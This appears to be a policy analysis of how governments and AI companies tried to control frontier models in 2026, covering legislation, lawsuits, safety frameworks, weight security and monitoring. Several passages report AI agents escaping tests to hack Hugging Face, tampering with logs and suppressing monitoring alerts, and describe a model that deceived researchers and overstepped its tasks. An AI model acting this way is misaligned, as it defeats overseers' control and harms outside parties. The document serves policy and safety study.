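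Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

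Cruz was working on his own bill with senators from both parties. An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled by the morning of Warner's request.

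The House has a more developed proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a stricter July bill that would cover any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that grow with the company's size. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

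If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The company could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. A company that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and breaking one wilfully would be a crime.

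The power to halt internal use addresses the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. The bill's reporting rules would probably have covered it, because they list loss of control as a critical safety incident. But OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, and a regulator relying on the company's reports could not have found out sooner.

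The fines are less of a deterrent than they seem. At $10 million a day, defying a 90-day order would cost $900 million, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding. In the earlier game between two racing firms, the prize is too large for such a fine to deter a firm that expects to win. Prison is a stronger threat because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

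None of these bills was law by early December. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto. Some Republicans may vote with them. Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, wants mandatory testing of frontier models before release.

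### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and send summaries to the state of its assessments of risk from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

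The leading companies had already published safety policies, so SB 53 required little new writing, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a law, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the law explicitly regulates model development. The main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

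SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that this clause applies because the agents tampered with logs, but would also have to prove the greater risk.

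On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law to sue OpenAI in San Francisco over the hack of Hugging Face. He accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*) and of creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. He also cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

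Bonta wants civil penalties, an order to change the risky practices and any profits from them. The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on what the court counts as a violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californian customers. The order could matter more than either sum, because a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests models it never sells. A coalition of advocacy groups asked for much more on 12 November, when it sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

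The White House and many Republicans in Congress want to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but a president can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not overridden them. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect generally applicable laws, so Bonta could probably still have brought his case. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal rules.

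### Europe's first questions

The EU's AI Act is the strictest binding law on frontier models outside China. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale before August 2025.

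The EU has postponed most of its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. But its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

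The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about the summer's break-ins insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Unlike a voluntary system, the EU's system has a next step when a company's account is incomplete, although requesting information is far from changing how a company trains its models.

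Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The commentary in Huxiu points to the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's research models may therefore fall outside it. This defence is weaker for Anthropic, because it sold one of the models involved in its incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, to customers.

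Even after a clear victory, the Commission could keep a model out of Europe but couldn't send inspectors to close a training run in Texas. A company that wants European customers has good reason to cooperate, but one that kept its best model for internal use would have much less to lose by refusing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's most forceful action against an AI company in 2026 was an attempt to remove the company's restrictions on how its AI could be used. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

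On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could give an adversary a way into military systems. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

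Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove that officials had illegally punished it for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These early rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

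The dispute gives mixed evidence about state power. The government could hurt Anthropic's business within a day, and it could find another supplier. But it did not make the company drop its two conditions, and a judge limited how far it could punish the company for refusing. Officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, but didn't do so. The court rulings concerned retaliation and procurement, so they have little bearing on whether Congress could impose safety rules on Anthropic. Congress almost certainly could, as it already does for drug makers and airlines.

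### A request to pause cryptography research

A second test began in early December. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

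On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The NSA also had to rely on persuasion with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s. This time it has only two companies to persuade, and they told the government about the weaknesses themselves. But the knowledge may not stay with them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will remain inside one country or a few laboratories.

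So far the government has asked the companies for something, received part of it and not publicly insisted on the rest. This doesn't show that the government is powerless, because the companies were responding to a request rather than an order, and officials may still be negotiating. If the companies defied a binding order, that would be evidence that the government can't control them.

Federal control is weak mostly because the government has chosen not to regulate more strictly. The June order rejected licensing, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, declined to promise any legislation. The same administration wrote a detailed, binding rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, with deadlines and licences, so it can regulate technology companies when it wants to. Some practical limits would remain even if it changed its mind. Inspectors know less about the models than the companies do,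 reports arrive late, and American law doesn't bind developers in China.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Only an agreement could extend control to both the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control".

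The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. An unwritten promise is easier to deny, and each side can remember it differently. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that a person turns the system on.

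A written commitment would not be enough, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. No inspector could tell from outside whether a drone had waited for human approval. The incident channel is the most useful result of the two summits, because it could work without inspections or much trust. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the American side knew whose agents they were.

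### Nationalise, ban or leave alone

Some people would nationalise AI companies rather than rely on requests and fines. One is Spencer Ackerman, an American journalist known for reporting on government surveillance. The case for nationalisation starts with the companies' own warnings, such as the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" described in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus. It is strange to leave such a technology to firms whose investors expect them to sell as much of it as possible. Public ownership would end the commercial race within the United States and make elected officials answerable for the result. It would also give the government the engineers and records that regulators lack.

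Nationalising AI developers would be expensive and would need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, and the Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes. OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion and the $2 trillion that Anthropic hoped for together equal about half of annual federal spending. The Pentagon dispute suggests a more serious objection. Anthropic could refuse to let Claude be used for mass surveillance because it was a private company, whereas a nationalised developer would have answered to the officials who wanted the restriction removed. A civilian agency with its own legal limits would reduce this danger, but only while the government obeyed those limits.

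The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would apply to any owner, including the state, so it would not hand a superintelligence to the government. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there may be no second chance, a ban has to come before anyone can prove that it is necessary.

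A ban on superintelligence is hard to define. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is a clearer target, but METR thinks AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. Inspectors would then need to see the company's internal research. A national ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the November summit produced nothing close to a matching promise.

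Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects government control of this kind. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to build new technology by default while the law deals with harms as they appear. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he warned that worldwide control of AI could itself be dangerous, because enforcing it would require sweeping surveillance and concentrated power. Licensing also tends to protect large companies, which can afford the lawyers, from smaller rivals.

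Bonta's lawsuit partly supports Thierer, because a state used laws written long before frontier models against a leading developer within four months of the attack becoming public. This approach suits harms that a court can measure and a company can afford to repair, such as OpenAI compensating Hugging Face for 41 compromised servers. It is less suited to a pandemic, because no AI company could afford to pay for the damage.

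## Companies' control over their own models

A court or regulator can give an order, but the company that holds the weights has to carry it out. Controlling a model means deciding whether to build and release it, keeping it from people who aren't meant to have it, and making it behave as intended. In 2026 the leading companies did best with decisions about release, and their worst failures happened in internal tests and research runs.

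### From test results to safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and governments later based laws such as California's SB 53 on the same idea.

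The rules require Anthropic to add safeguards when a model has certain dangerous abilities. For example, if tests suggest that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic has to run classifiers. These are separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic also has to vet any customers it exempts from the classifiers, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, and guard the model's weights more closely. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable.

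The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 sets four thresholds. For each, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to show.

| If a model could … | Anthropic plans to … | Every developer should show that … |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic scientific training make known types of biological or chemical weapon | keep or improve its present filters and security | individuals and small teams gain little power to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing the model |
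| help expert teams make far deadlier weapons | apply the same protections to more kinds of request | well-funded groups gain little such power either |
| sabotage important work that people trust it with | publish what it knows about the model's abilities and behaviour | the model won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams | log and analyse all critical development work, and research stronger security | neither hostile states nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe |

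The thresholds have been hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but stronger models are available before the trials finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act.

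The company also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Its chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve, but only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being risky too.

### What withholding Mythos bought

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access to only about 50 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them search their own software for flaws before criminals had a comparable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

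Anthropic then widened access in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public but kept the less restricted Mythos 5 limited to approved users, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. The first partners therefore had a nine-week head start on the general public.

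By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Build Fast with AI reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox. An attacker with a similar model could have found many of these first. Nobody can count how many attacks the fixes prevented, though, and finding flaws is faster than fixing them. A team that can fix five serious flaws a week needs 40 weeks to fix 200.

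None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's February policy covers hacking, so the year's best-known decision to withhold a model came from executives' judgement rather than a rule in the policy. The decision is good evidence that a company can hold back a product it could have sold, but it gives little support to the idea that such policies make companies do so.

### The end of the promise to pause

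On 24 February, six weeks before it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the strictest promise. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for later levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive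 told TIME it made no sense to make safety promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Their complaint has merit, because a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. But the company's reasoning matches the simple two-firm game, in which a firm that pauses while its rival races does worst. Leaving the promise in place while expecting to break it would have been more misleading than withdrawing it.

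Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the risks are contained. Neither condition covers the most likely case, in which several companies are a few months apart and at least one is careless.

### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

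The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and the company based its decision on an expected one. That is sensible, because researchers have already finished the work behind a new model by the time benchmarks show faster progress. The measured figure was also close to the limit. In August Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version of the report. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it covers or how much acceleration it expects from them.

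Meeting the threshold called for the plans in the last row of the table, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it didn't trigger a pause. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, six weeks yields roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2024 and most of 2025.

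Amodei announced the changes in an essay and described the company's actions as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

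In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

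So both companies slowed down somewhat without an agreement, which neither firm would do in the simple two-firm game. The payoffs had probably changed, because after the summer's break-ins a company that sold a misbehaving model risked lawsuits and stricter laws. A delay of some weeks also sacrifices far less than an open-ended pause, so these decisions don't show that either company would accept a long pause.

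### Keeping a model in the intended hands

A company that withholds a model still has to stop people from stealing it. RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand determined operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. For models that could automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level across the industry, but it doesn't promise to reach it by itself.

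One simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, which Anthropic began doing in 2025. Copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection takes about a quarter of an hour. At a thousandth of that speed it would take more than nine days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing.

The known leaks mostly came through people who had been trusted with access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked a version of one of the French company's models. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. That was less serious than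 a theft of weights, which a company can't reverse by closing an account.

Wider access makes such leaks more likely. If each partner organisation had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in over a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic had a good reason to add partners, since each new one could protect more software, but a programme of that size can't rely on perfect secrecy.

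In 2026, independent researchers found security flaws at OpenAI that let them see employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. The researchers said OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that this was to be expected from a laboratory that had grown so fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting itself.

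None of these cases involved a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Companies also have to guard against their own AI agents, which, like those that got into OpenAI's research cluster, don't have to break in from outside.

### What training and monitoring achieve

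Training has improved models' behavior but has not made them dependable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation of its own break-in, but were still sometimes willing to cause severe harm.

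Filters against misuse have improved more clearly. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that could find jailbreaks (ways past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of outside attempts on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, and the comparison covered only one kind of misuse. The system also helps only if staff fix the weaknesses it finds.

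Monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour in time to stop it. Suppose a company's agents do a million jobs a day and ten become dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand, produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. If one person can check 50 alarms a day, the company needs about 20 people. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless jobs cuts that to three. Good monitoring therefore depends on staff as well as software. It also depends on someone having the authority to stop the work.

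OpenAI had suitable monitoring last summer but didn't use it in its hacking tests. According to an OpenAI technical report, the company switched off certain safeguards in these tests so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Removing refusals made sense, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its hacking ability. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents without making them less capable.

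Monitoring may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's tools for reading a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

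### Warnings from employees

Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the start of the New York Times story from 29 September. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

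This is stronger evidence than most accounts by former or unnamed staff, because the reporters saw the messages and the failure that employees feared later happened. OpenAI had already admitted some of it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the company's August report on the warning signs it missed or failed to act on. In the report, OpenAI also promises tighter security and monitoring, and a central team to respond to incidents. According to 凤凰网's summary, OpenAI has also paused training of its most advanced models.

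The doubts have since spread to other staff and to Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

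The article is poor evidence of how common the doubts are, because Mills spoke to just over two dozen of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Anthropic's reply is more informative, and the summer's break-ins support its point, since a research model that OpenAI kept internal carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

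On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cite its abandoned promise to pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

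Anthropic's defence is that a responsible company at the front can lead others to act more responsibly. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that rivals then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The early spread of safety frameworks supports his account. But Anthropic can also influence others to do less, because withdrawing its pause commitment gave other companies a reason not to make one.

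Critics can also point to financial incentives. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 800 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October version of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it didn't intend to slow down alone. But investors may mind delays less than executives fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on news of the November pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the market punishes every delay.

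Anthropic's legal structure is supposed to protect it from such pressure. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the law requires directors to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests. But the seven founders will control just over half of the votes on most other matters, so the company still depends heavily on their judgement.

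### A standards body for the industry

Companies could avoid part of this dilemma by following common rules. Anthropic's policy proposes that standards organisations and auditors review developers' safety arguments until governments can do so. Since 2023 the leading companies have shared safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the forum can't order a member to delay a model.

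The American nuclear industry has a working system for policing itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every plant. Its grades matter because they affect what a plant pays for insurance, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down if pressure from the industry fails. A similar body for AI would need access to unreleased models and internal test runs, and a way to penalize low grades. A body that only inspected products before release would have missed the test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

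Companies can agree on common rules for testing more easily than on common rules for speed, because competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants legislation. His proposals include risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees, and limits on speed that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

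### Impossible, or rushed

Haste caused most of last summer's worst failures. OpenAI already had monitoring that would have caught its agents, and two employees had asked for more of it, but executives were in a hurry. Kapoor and Narayanan's hope that investment could let control keep pace is reasonable for such failures.

Companies lack time between one model and the next, and executives willing to use that time for safety when a launch date is close. A lack of money doesn't explain their safety problems well. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand in October, enough to pay 1,000 security engineers $1 million each a year for more than a century.

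Other problems would remain even if every company slowed down. A company probably can't protect its model weights from the best state hackers without government help, however much it spends. Nobody yet knows how to read a model's internal activity well enough to be sure what it will do, and more research may or may not solve that. These gaps are good reasons not to assume that a company can control a much stronger model just because it has controlled its current ones, though they don't prove that control is impossible.

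Anthropic's six-week delay will be a small test of how much extra time helps. If its planned security improvements are ready in January, the company will have shown that a short delay can fix at least some of the problems. If they aren't, it will have to either delay longer or train the model anyway, and its policy no longer includes a general promise to wait.
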